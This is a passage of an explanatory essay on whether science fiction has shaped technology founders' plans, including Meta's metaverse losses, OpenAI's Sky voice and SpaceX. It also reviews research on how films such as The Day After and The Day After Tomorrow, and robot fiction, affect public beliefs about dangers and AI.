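The yearly loss at Meta's Reality Labs division almost doubled while revenue stayed flat. In July 2026, TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the division's total losses at close to $88 billion. Yang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews that it lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $443 million.

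The metaverse accounts for only part of this cost, though many people attribute all of it to the metaverse. Reality Labs also develops games and augmented-reality devices, and makes smart glasses with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. A reader of Stephenson's essay raised this objection, arguing that practical glasses need the same research on sensors and optics. The objection is fair, but the division's revenue has been flat even though it includes the glasses, which have sold well, so sales of headsets and virtual worlds have presumably fallen.

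Zuckerberg hoped that the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. In early 2026 the Meta executive Ryan (2026) conceded in *Our Renewed Focus in 2026* that virtual reality had not grown as much or as quickly as the company had hoped. Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual-world service, would become "almost exclusively mobile". Ahmad (2026) reports in *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* that Meta announced on 17 March that it would remove the service from its headsets in June, then reversed the decision within days after users complained. Luna (2026) explains in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that headsets kept only the older worlds, not those built with Meta's newer software. In November some users found that the feed of virtual worlds had disappeared from the phone app too.

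UC Today quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, as saying that the vision of combining Horizon with virtual reality was "overwrought" and that the investment was "bigger than the growth of this ecosystem will allow".

The metaverse attracted other companies' money, much as sociologists of expectations would predict. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, raised a billion dollars for its own metaverse plans in April 2021. Nike bought a company that sold digital collectibles and closed it about three years later. Speculators bought plots of virtual land, but by 2024 the average price had fallen 72% from its 2022 peak. According to Pixel Envy, the pandemic made people take the metaverse more seriously than they otherwise would have. That seems likely, though ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes it hard to tell what ended the enthusiasm.

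A company can develop headsets because its rivals are developing them, but consumers don't have that reason to buy one. Meta could keep developing them even without customers because its advertising business made an operating profit of more than $100 billion in 2025.

Shared virtual worlds are nevertheless popular. Stephenson puts *Roblox* at about 380 million monthly users and *Minecraft* at about 60 million, though he has a stake in such worlds, since he is now writing code for them in a programming language that Epic is developing. If these games count as the metaverse, it was popular before Facebook changed its name to Meta. The company has not yet found the demand for a metaverse that requires goggles.

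Stephenson says he put goggles in *Snow Crash* because of what computers were like in 1990, when he was writing it. Screens were heavy and blurry, and it was reasonable to think that good three-dimensional pictures would need a display on the head. Then graphics cards improved, and cheap flat screens became good enough. His engineering guess turned out to be wrong, but readers went on associating the metaverse with goggles.

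He also points out that a novel's plot gives Hiro urgent things to do in the Metaverse, whereas someone who builds a real one may find "a lot of randos milling around waiting for something to happen". *Fortnite* solves this by giving players a match that ends after about twenty minutes. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that fiction rewards drama rather than sensible problem solving. She thinks it is good for brainstorming but not for product development.

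Meta is still investing in headsets. In September, Meta (2026) introduced virtual reality glasses that weigh 100 grams, and presented them as a way to watch films, watch games as if from courtside, and work. Six months earlier, Stephenson complained that headset makers often fall back on films and virtual meetings, which the headset company Magic Leap was already demonstrating when he worked there. Meta expects its Reality Labs division to lose about $15 billion in 2027, less than in 2026 but more than in 2022.

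### *Her* and the talking assistant

Scarlett Johansson voices Samantha, the AI assistant in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013). Apple had already put a talking assistant, Siri, on the iPhone in 2011, and Jonze has traced his idea to a chat program he tried online about a decade before making the film.

Sam Altman has openly said he likes the film *Her*. In September 2023 he told a conference audience that it had been prophetic about how people would use AI. When OpenAI presented a faster, more expressive voice for ChatGPT in May 2024, he posted the word "her" and wrote on his blog that the new voice "feels like AI from the movies".

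A week later Johansson said in a statement that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, telling her that her voice would be comforting to people, and that she had declined for personal reasons. He contacted her agent again two days before the presentation, but the product came out before they could speak. She was shocked that one of the voices, Sky, sounded "eerily similar" to her own. She took Altman's post as a hint that the resemblance was deliberate, and her lawyers asked OpenAI to explain how it had made the voice.

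OpenAI withdrew its Sky voice but denied copying Scarlett Johansson's. It said Sky was the natural speaking voice of another professional actress, and that it had chosen five voices from more than 400 submissions. The actors recorded their voices in June and July 2023. Altman added that OpenAI had cast the actress before anyone approached Johansson, and that it had never meant Sky to sound like her.

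If OpenAI's dates are right, the approach to Johansson cannot have led to the choice of Sky. The film could still have influenced the kind of voice the company wanted, but neither statement shows whether it did. Altman did want the actress from *Her* as well, and by Johansson's account he wanted her to help people feel comfortable with AI. On that account, he was using the film to win acceptance for AI, and he would hardly have needed it to think of a talking computer. The film didn't have to create demand either, because ChatGPT already had about a hundred million weekly users.

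### Rockets

Elon Musk has said that reading science fiction as a child made him want to build spaceships, and he cites Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels as an influence on his company SpaceX. In the novels, a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and sets up a colony to preserve knowledge, much like Musk's argument for settling Mars. In January 2026, Musk told the US Secretary of War and Pentagon leaders at SpaceX's Texas base, "We want to make Star Trek real, OK?"

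The fiction has also affected names and appearances. SpaceX lands rockets on barges named after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novels. Musk told investors in his car company, Tesla, to expect something "like cyberpunk Blade Runner" before it unveiled the angular Cybertruck in 2019. Because he said this beforehand, it is good evidence that fiction influenced the design, although Tesla would have made a pickup truck anyway.

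The novels' influence on Musk's goal is harder to judge. In 2001 he was involved with the Mars Society, run by Robert Zubrin, the engineer whose plan for reaching the planet appears in *Mission to Mars*. Musk first wanted to land a small greenhouse on Mars to revive public interest in space, and he started SpaceX after finding that rockets cost too much. The novels may have made him receptive, but Zubrin's proposals and the price of a launch influenced the decision more directly.

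Unlike Meta, SpaceX could also sell a service that people wanted while it worked towards Mars, because governments and satellite operators were already paying for launches.

Jeff Bezos cites Gerard O'Neill's *The High Frontier* (1976), which describes huge rotating settlements in space. The book is an engineering proposal with some invented letters from settlers, and O'Neill was a physicist at Princeton, where Bezos studied. Critics often list it as science fiction that billionaires have misread, but Bezos's space plans are weaker evidence for the influence of novels than those lists suggest. The novelist Neal Stephenson did contribute more directly to Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, where he worked part-time in its early years.

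### What AI company leaders write

The heads of AI companies are more cautious about fiction in their essays than Musk is on stage. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took the title of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) from a poem by Richard Brautigan. In the essay, he advises people who write about powerful AI to avoid a "sci-fi" tone because it makes readers take the claims less seriously. Yet he ends with Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from a generous, cooperative society beats the emperor of a brutal empire at its own game. Amodei uses the story to argue that cooperative values can win. He begins a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence.

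Altman similarly conceded in his essay *Reflections* (2025) that OpenAI's aim of building superintelligence "sounds like science fiction right now". As with Bezos's delivery drones, the comparison makes the plan vivid but also makes it sound unlikely.

None of this shows that the stories led to the companies' aims. Amodei and Musk both admire Banks, whose novels describe a society that has abolished money and lets benevolent machines run most things. But they have drawn rather different politics from him, and no one could have predicted either man's company from the novels alone.

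### The Torment Nexus

The British science fiction writer Charles Stross thinks founders have taken the gadgets from these stories and ignored the warnings. In a talk in November 2023, which Willison quotes, he said they had read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He repeated the argument in an opinion article for Scientific American (2023), using Zuckerberg's metaverse and Musk's plans for Mars as examples, and ended with Blechman's joke about the Torment Nexus.

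Stross also blames the stories, arguing that American science fiction inherited a faith in technical solutions and a taste for conquering frontiers from editors such as Gernsback and John W. Campbell. He says authors are entertainers who recycle one another's material to please an audience, rather like a language model trained on the output of earlier models. In his view, any foresight is accidental.

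Taşkale argues from individual stories. In *Snow Crash* the American government has collapsed, franchises run daily life, and the Metaverse is the only place where the hero has any dignity. The surveillance company Palantir takes its name from the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, which help ruin two of the people who use them. These descriptions are fair, and it does seem strange to name a surveillance company after the stones.

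The economics blogger Noah Smith replies, in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, that few of Stross's examples come from cautionary tales. Writers usually present space settlement and longer lives as good things. Smith also points out that Stross's two accusations conflict, because if founders absorbed the politics of Gernsback and Campbell, they didn't misread those stories. Stross could answer that founders misread some books and agreed with others, but he would then have to show which book had which effect, which he doesn't do.

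Another difficulty for the argument that Zuckerberg missed Stephenson's warning is that Stephenson does not write about the Metaverse as something nobody should build. He worked on headsets at Magic Leap, he is now helping to build virtual worlds, and his advice to future companies is mostly about doing it better. The society in his novel is a warning, but it is much less clear that the technology is. Taşkale, too, reads selectively when he calls the *Foundation* novels works of "democratic imagination". The hidden scholars he praises steer everyone else in secret, and some can alter people's minds.

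Scholars have mostly sided with Stross. Boucher and McAvan (2026) report general agreement that the billionaires have turned dystopia into utopia. They also quote the commentator Sam Freedman, who suggests instead that technology leaders see these dystopias as prophecies of a world they must escape. If he is right, the founders noticed the warning and responded by planning their own escape.

Smith's more important objection is that founders may pick stories that suit their existing plans rather than get their plans from the stories, because science fiction is politically varied enough for people to find whatever they already believe. The technology analyst Dan Wang and the political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (2026), describe Silicon Valley as dressing its ambitions in 1950s science fiction. Taşkale accepts much of this. He says that fiction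 need not precede or cause the projects, but that it makes certain ambitions seem thinkable and natural.

Facebook's 2015 memo, written six years before the company was renamed, suggests that it used fiction to justify its plans, whereas Abrash's account, written before he had a headset to sell, suggests that fiction had a real influence. A justification may still have effects if it persuades investors or officials. Werdmuller (2023), in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, highlights a remark from Stross's talk about science fiction's role in "providing justifications". But nobody has shown that an investor backed Meta, or that a general bought a launch, because of the novel or the television series.

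Writers and filmmakers have little control over what people do with their work. Musk wanted a truck that looked like *Blade Runner*, while the British manager whom Mason-Wilkes interviewed saw the same film and helped to design a less intrusive aircraft. Smith recalls that Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of bond trading and then heard from readers who wanted to become bond traders. Meta never contacted Stephenson about the metaverse, and he found out after a former colleague texted him.

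## Do films and novels change what the public thinks about a danger or a technology?

We know how Asimov's novels affected Elon Musk mostly from his own account, because nobody questioned him before and after he first read them. Researchers can get better evidence from ordinary audiences by surveying people before and after a film, or by randomly choosing who reads a story and who doesn't. They are usually looking for narrative persuasion, a change in beliefs or attitudes that comes from following a story rather than from weighing an argument.

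### Absorption in a story

The best-known explanation of narrative persuasion is transportation, or absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a state in which a person's attention, mental images and feelings all converge on the events of the story. They borrow the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it and comes back a little different. A transported reader may not notice somebody coming into the room, and may also lose sight of facts that contradict the story.

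Green and Brock think that readers absorbed in a story are less likely to dispute its claims, because few people want to stop in the middle of a good story to examine them. Green and Brock also suggest that a vivid story feels a little like first-hand experience, and that readers may pick up the opinions of characters they like.

In most of their experiments, people read "Murder at the Mall", the surgeon Sherwin Nuland's true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping centre. They then rated fifteen statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale. Readers with higher total scores agreed more with the beliefs the story implied and thought better of its main characters. In the second experiment, they also noticed fewer false notes in the text. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no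 difference. If that holds more widely, knowing that a film is invented does not stop a viewer from believing parts of it.

Absorbed readers might be the ones who already agreed with the story. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock gave 258 people a different story and used reading instructions to make some of them less absorbed. Those people's beliefs were less in line with the story. This is better evidence that absorption itself affects beliefs, though it doesn't show that absorbed readers argued back less.

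### How large the effect is

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 77 randomised experiments on films, television series and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. In 63 of the experiments, researchers compared people who received a story with people who received an unrelated message or none. On average, the story moved people towards its message by 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers use it as a common unit to combine surveys with different scales.

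If the public were split 50 to 50 on a question and opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 standard deviations would change the split to about 59 to 41. By psychologists' usual rule of thumb this is a small effect, but it could decide a close referendum.

The effect of an ordinary film on an ordinary audience is probably smaller. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories, where participants have little choice but to watch. In field experiments it was 0.11, which would turn an even split into about 54 to 46, and the margin of error includes no effect. When it was unclear which way a story ought to move people, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the change and ignored its direction, which can only raise the average.

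About two-thirds of the pooled papers concern health or prejudice, and the listed topics don't include new technologies. Separate research covers attitudes to robots and AI. The pool does include research on popular films about the future, such as *The Hunger Games*. Stories made mainly to entertain were about as persuasive as stories that a researcher, charity or government had designed to persuade, but the two kinds mostly dealt with different topics in different settings. These findings don't show how far a film could make people want a flying car, which is closer to what Kirby claims for diegetic prototypes.

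Other researchers have found quite different averages, partly because they made different comparisons. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found correlations of 0.17 to 0.19 between receiving a story and holding beliefs, attitudes and intentions that agree with it, equivalent to a bit more than a third of a standard deviation. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, found a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, treat this figure as the advantage of a story over other kinds of message, such as a brochure. Their own estimate of that advantage, measured immediately after people received the message, is 0.14.

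Oschatz and Marker also checked how much of this advantage comes from absorption. Stories absorbed people more than other messages did, but this accounted for only about 0.01 of the 0.14. The estimate is rough because it rests on few studies, but it suggests that absorption, the best-known explanation of narrative persuasion, accounts for only a small part of the effect. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-story message of similar content, and could not detect a reliable difference between the two. They suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract larger audiences.

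### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and leaves the survivors to die slowly of radiation sickness. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, a history of the broadcast by Overpeck (2012), describes how people on both sides of the debate over nuclear weapons expected the film to change minds. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties to recruit new members. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

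The most direct test found that a film did not change what the public thought about a danger. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports random nationwide telephone surveys from the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some done before the film and some after it. Views on armaments and nuclear war stayed much the same. Messages to the White House, Congress, the network, counselling services and antinuclear groups also showed no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was a rally-round-the-flag effect that helped President Reagan, even though many people thought the film attacked his policies.

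An interview the network showed straight after the film may help explain why people rallied to the president. In it, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the film showed nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had rested on this view for decades. Viewers could therefore accept the film's message and still support the government. Some of the people who answered the later survey may have heard him, though a frightening film might make people rally to a president even without such an interview.

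Support for a freeze had little room to grow. By 1982, according to Overpeck, as many as eight in ten people supported one in polls, but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to such a treaty. A film about burns and radiation sickness gave them no reason to trust the Soviet Union more. People with firm views interpreted the film to fit them. In a television news programme that followed two families, the one that favoured deterrence called the film propaganda, and the one that favoured a freeze called it a slap in the face for complacent people.

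Researchers who asked about feelings and expectations found large changes. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. By the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and had less wish to survive it. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help to prevent it, yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially those who had watched the film.

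Schofield and Pavelchak point out that the opinion polls had concentrated on government policy, so their results don't contradict the polls. The film made people think more about nuclear war, and more gloomily, without changing what they thought the government should do. Their evidence on intentions is the weakest, because Crossen and colleagues looked for the corresponding behaviour nationally and didn't find it. Six months later, one high school student told the *New York Times* that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their vote. Another said that he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days and then got tired of it.

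It is hard to say how typical this pattern is of fiction. Rahmani and colleagues cite experiments from 1982 in which media exposure changed which issues people thought about but not their opinions on them. But only four of the studies they pooled measured how important people thought an issue was. The average effect in those four was 0.16 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero.

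Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred among people who had not watched the film. They attribute this to the controversy over the film, which was on magazine covers and news programmes for weeks. That is plausible, but international tension was also high that autumn. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to put new missiles in West Germany. Because answers changed among both viewers and non-viewers, a before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the news.

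### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Researchers in three countries were able to study the same film, Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). In it, global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic, and a new ice age covers the northern hemisphere within days. Climate scientists take a weakening of the current seriously, but not the sudden ice age.

The American study, Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), found that the film had a considerable impact on viewers, increasing their sense of danger from global warming. It used two nationally representative surveys, one a week before the film's release and one four weeks after. The second included extra viewers so that Leiserowitz could compare them with people who hadn't seen the film.

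British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* became more concerned about climate change but thought they were less likely to experience it. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, gave a questionnaire to filmgoers in Norwich just before and just after the film, and 301 people completed both parts. Average concern rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their estimate of how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

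In Germany, perceived likelihood fell much more. For *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) asked cinema audiences in six cities, before and after the film, how probable a change in the global climate was. They matched the answers of 1,118 people.

| Answer | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| Rather improbable | 7.9% | 10.6% |
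| Very improbable | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Careless answers can't explain the change, because they would go in both directions about equally, whereas 247 people left the top category and only 69 joined it. Most of those who left moved down one step, so the film made people less certain but created few new sceptics. It also didn't make viewers fatalistic. About 82% thought its message was that we must save the climate to avoid a disaster, and they were more optimistic afterwards that people could still hold back climate change.

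Reusswig and colleagues had expected the opposite result. They offer an explanation that they call highly speculative. Viewers thought of climate change as slow warming that would mostly affect distant countries, and then saw a sudden ice age in Manhattan. They may have reasoned that if this was climate change, they were no longer so sure it would happen. This fits what viewers said they had learned, since 19% mentioned ocean currents and 15% mentioned cold or an ice age. The British focus groups that met a month after the film also support it. One participant complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and another said the world can't freeze in a day.

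The British and German results are therefore similar, and the American one differs partly because the researchers asked a different question. A person can become more worried about a danger and also think it less probable. The American survey reached many viewers some time after they had seen the film, when they had perhaps forgotten details of the ice age, whereas the British and German viewers filled in their second questionnaires as they left the cinema. Nine in ten German viewers already thought climate change probable before seeing the film, so their answers had more room to fall than to rise.

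Leiserowitz compared viewers with non-viewers, so some of the difference he found may have existed before the viewers saw the film. The British and German researchers avoided this problem by questioning the same people before and after the film, but they had no comparison group of people who hadn't seen it.

### How long the effects last

Some psychologists expect a story's effect to grow with time, which they call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget where they heard a claim before they forget the claim itself. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested for a sleeper effect in 81 people, who read either a story containing some false statements about the real world or a control story. Readers of the false statements tended to believe them, and the effect was larger in a group that answered two weeks later.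 But the two stories and two testing times split the participants into groups of only about twenty.

Larger collections of studies don't show this growth. Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 studies that measured people immediately and again one day to six months later. The advantage of stories over other messages was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, which is no real difference. They conclude that the advantage persists.

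But Oschatz and Marker also found that the advantage shrank by about 0.002 standard deviations for each extra day before the later test. They treat this as close to zero, but over 62 days, the average delay, it adds up to about 0.12, most of the advantage they found. The two results are hard to reconcile, and 14 studies, nearly all about health, are probably too few to settle the matter. Even a lasting advantage would not mean that the effect itself lasts, because both kinds of message could be losing their effect together.

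In the studies that Rahmani and colleagues collected, the average effect was 0.27 when measured immediately and 0.20 when measured more than a day later, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the immediate and delayed measurements mostly come from different studies. In almost all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects, the effects declined. Even Green and Appel (2024), in a review that defends the importance of transportation, write that stories change people "at least temporarily".

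A study of *The Age of Stupid* (2009) shows this decline in more detail. The film is part documentary and part fiction, with Pete Postlethwaite as an old man in a ruined 2055 who looks through footage from 2008 and wonders why nobody acted. Its makers said they wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals’ attitudes*, questioned 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema just before and just after they saw it, and again after about ten weeks and fifteen months, when 104 of them remained in the study.

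Just after the film, viewers were more motivated to act and more likely to think they could do something, but both measures had returned to their starting levels by the ten-week survey. The share who agreed that they already did as much as they could fell from 66% to 52% just after the film, and was 64.5% fifteen months later. Only the share who believed it was worth lobbying politicians ended clearly lower than it started, at 80% compared with 89%. The film probably didn't cause that drop, because the figure had hardly changed just after the screening. The Copenhagen climate conference, which disappointed many campaigners, took place between the last two surveys.

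Howell also checked what people did. Twenty of the viewers who stayed to the end had said that, because of the film, they planned to take holidays without flying that year. Nine of them flew anyway, about as many as one would expect if the intention had made no difference. People who had other reasons for deciding not to fly were more likely to keep to their decision.

Viewers' memories of the film's influence were unreliable. In the last survey, 16 people said they had turned down their heating, or had started doing so more, because of the film, but 12 of them had told Howell a year earlier that they were doing it for some other reason. Martin Cooper may have misremembered the influence of *Star Trek* in much the same way, though unlike the Edinburgh viewers, he had a television producer encouraging him.

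### Self-selection, demand effects and publicity

People choose which films to see, and this can distort a study's results in either direction. Before *The Age of Stupid* began, 86.5% of the Edinburgh viewers who completed every survey were already "very concerned" about climate change. Comparing them with the general public would have made the film look extremely persuasive, while comparing their own answers before and after could hardly show any increase. The viewers who dropped out were somewhat less committed than those who stayed. *The Day After Tomorrow* drew a broader audience. In Norwich, 74% came because they liked the trailer and only 5% because they were interested in climate or environmental films, though 36% of the German viewers mentioned an interest in the climate.

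Researchers can also influence answers without meaning to. People who answer questions about climate change, watch a film about it and then answer the same questions again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. Psychologists call the effect on their answers a demand effect. Lowe and colleagues tried to limit it by listing climate change among other global problems, such as AIDS and terrorism, and by saying they were from the University of East Anglia without mentioning its climate research centre. The German interviewers said they came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The German study's main result was that viewers thought climate change less probable after the film, and the introduction makes this more credible, because viewers who wanted to please a climate institute would be unlikely to give that answer.

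The increase in concern in Norwich is more doubtful. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither. Lowe and colleagues suggest that viewers may connect all environmental problems, or perhaps a disaster film makes people anxious for an evening. One focus group member said that he spent about a month after seeing the zombie film *28 Days Later* thinking about how he would protect his family, and that *The Day After Tomorrow* affected him no more than any other film.

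Publicity is harder to account for because it starts before the film's release. German newspapers, magazines and talk shows discussed *The Day After Tomorrow* for weeks before it came out, and cinemagoers filled in the first questionnaires after that. Anyone whose mind the publicity had already changed would have seemed unaffected by the film. The American survey began a week before the release, but people were already arguing about the film's science.

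Randomised experiments remove self-selection, but they also leave out the magazine covers, televised debates and conversations at work that can surround a film. Much of *The Day After*'s effect on its audience may have come from these. Someone who never saw the film could still have worried about nuclear war that November because her neighbours were talking about it, yet in an experiment she would be in the control group.

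## Has fiction shaped what people expect of robots and artificial intelligence?

People who saw *The Day After Tomorrow* had also heard about the climate from newspapers, schools and weather forecasts, but few had encountered a real robot. As late as 2009, people worldwide bought only about 5.6 million household robots and 3.1 million entertainment robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and toys. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, infer from these sales that people take their attitudes to robots largely from films, newspapers and television. If so, fiction ought to influence opinions about robots and AI more than opinions about nuclear war. But most of the effects researchers have found are weak, and they are not all in the same direction.

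### What people think of first

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% mentioned fiction. The *Terminator* films, in which a defence system called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity, came up 35 times, and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, came up ten times. Almost half gave a general answer about technology, such as "computers". In another survey that spring, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans to describe AI in one word (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). Among them, 11% thought of a future technology, often a fictional machine such as R2-D2 from *Star Wars*.

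These counts may miss some of fiction's influence. The most common answer in the first survey, given by 554 people, was "robots", a word that comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.* But someone who gave that answer could just as well have been thinking of machines in a car factory.

People who first thought of a film when they thought of AI supported it no more or less than everyone else, although many of them had in mind a menacing machine such as the Terminator. Support was lower among people who first thought of dangers, such as lost jobs or surveillance, and higher among those who first thought of benefits.

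### What viewers report

People who are asked directly will usually say that fiction has influenced them. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of the 121 people surveyed in early 2023 said that science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly, though only 16 called the influence extreme. The researchers recruited on online forums, including some for science fiction and AI enthusiasts, then through their personal networks when too few people answered. A third of the respondents had doctorates. Viewers of *The Age of Stupid* in Edinburgh misremembered within about a year what the film had made them do, so people's estimates of how a lifetime of films has affected them deserve even less trust.

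Riek and colleagues gave 287 people a list of twelve films with robots as main characters, asked which ones they had seen, and separately measured their attitudes toward robots with an eleven-item questionnaire. Of these, 132 were at a London screening of *Blade Runner* in June 2010, where the audience came in costume and one of the researchers exhibited a robot that copied people's expressions. The other 155 answered online.

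People who had seen more of the films had warmer attitudes to robots, whether the robots in the films were friendly or menacing. The correlation was 0.28, so the number of films seen accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Three films with sympathetic robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were each weakly associated with warmer attitudes. None of the films with menacing robots was associated with colder attitudes.

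Riek and colleagues suggest that encountering robots in fiction may reduce prejudice against them, much as meeting members of an unfamiliar group of people tends to do. They also concede that people who enjoy science fiction were probably already interested in technology. The second explanation seems likelier, especially for people who went to see *Blade Runner* in costume.

Nader and colleagues found little difference between people who got their information about AI from entertainment and people who got it elsewhere. The first group was no more likely to believe that AI could take over the world. The differences were larger when the researchers asked whether films, series and games depict AI realistically. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, and the first two rows leave out people who answered "neither".

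| Belief about real AI | Among people who find screen AI realistic | Among people who find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic, not pessimistic, about AI's future | 83% | 64% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |

Nader and colleagues found that people who believed what they saw on screen were more hopeful about AI and less worried about its everyday harms. These people were also more likely to expect an apocalyptic robot, but the gap was only five percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

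The larger gaps could have arisen because fiction changed people's beliefs or because their existing beliefs affected which fiction they found realistic. The depictions that most respondents called realistic were those in *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot*. A viewer of *Her* may come to think that a person could love a machine, but someone who already thinks so will find the film more realistic.

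### The same people six months later

Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of their respondents again in September and October 2020, which let them partly separate the effect of science fiction on people's views of AI from the effect of those views on what people watch. In March, frequent viewers of science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than other people, and how often people watched it then did not predict any change in their views by the autumn.

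People who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable towards AI than people who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In August 2020, before the second round, UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*, an article on the University of Delaware's news site, reported that science fiction was one of many factors in people's views of AI. The later analysis supports that claim only for certain kinds of viewer.

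The link between watching science fiction and supporting AI seemed to depend on people's other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, Brewer and colleagues estimated support for AI at 2.89 for frequent viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among frequent viewers, support was 2.65 for those who never talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 1.77 for those who often did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which mostly presented AI as progress, made Hollywood's friendly machines seem more plausible, while frightening machines gave people more to talk about.

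This is a guess, since the researchers didn't record what anyone talked about. A person who follows the news, watches science fiction and discusses technology also belongs to both groups. Together, the combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences in opinion, and Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of them.

### "Killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons reply that the campaigners are exploiting fears that come from films. Paul Scharre, who has written a book on the subject, wondered whether people would fear such machines at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him and says that science fiction has influenced the public.

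Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test whether science fiction affects opinions of autonomous weapons. According to their account on the politics site Good Authority, they asked everyone which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. The survey also tested whether people objected more to the weapons when they were called "killer robots".

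Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the questions about films first. This was true only of the most devoted fans. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most raised moral or tactical objections.

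The experiment is good evidence against the charge that campaigners have frightened the public with a name. It is much weaker evidence on Scharre's question, because the people who weren't reminded of *The Terminator* had still been living in a world with it. Most Americans know roughly what happens in those films, including many who have never seen one, so another mention may add nothing. Young and Carpenter suggest that killer-robot films have no measurable effect on people who aren't fans, but they measured the effect of one more mention, which could be zero even if forty years of such films had made everyone a little more wary.

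The researchers chose at random who got the reminder, so it probably made fans more opposed, although findings about one part of a sample are more likely to be flukes. The study is weaker evidence that being a fan caused this response, because the researchers couldn't choose who was a fan. People who already distrust military technology may be drawn to films in which it goes wrong.

### From a picture to a whole film

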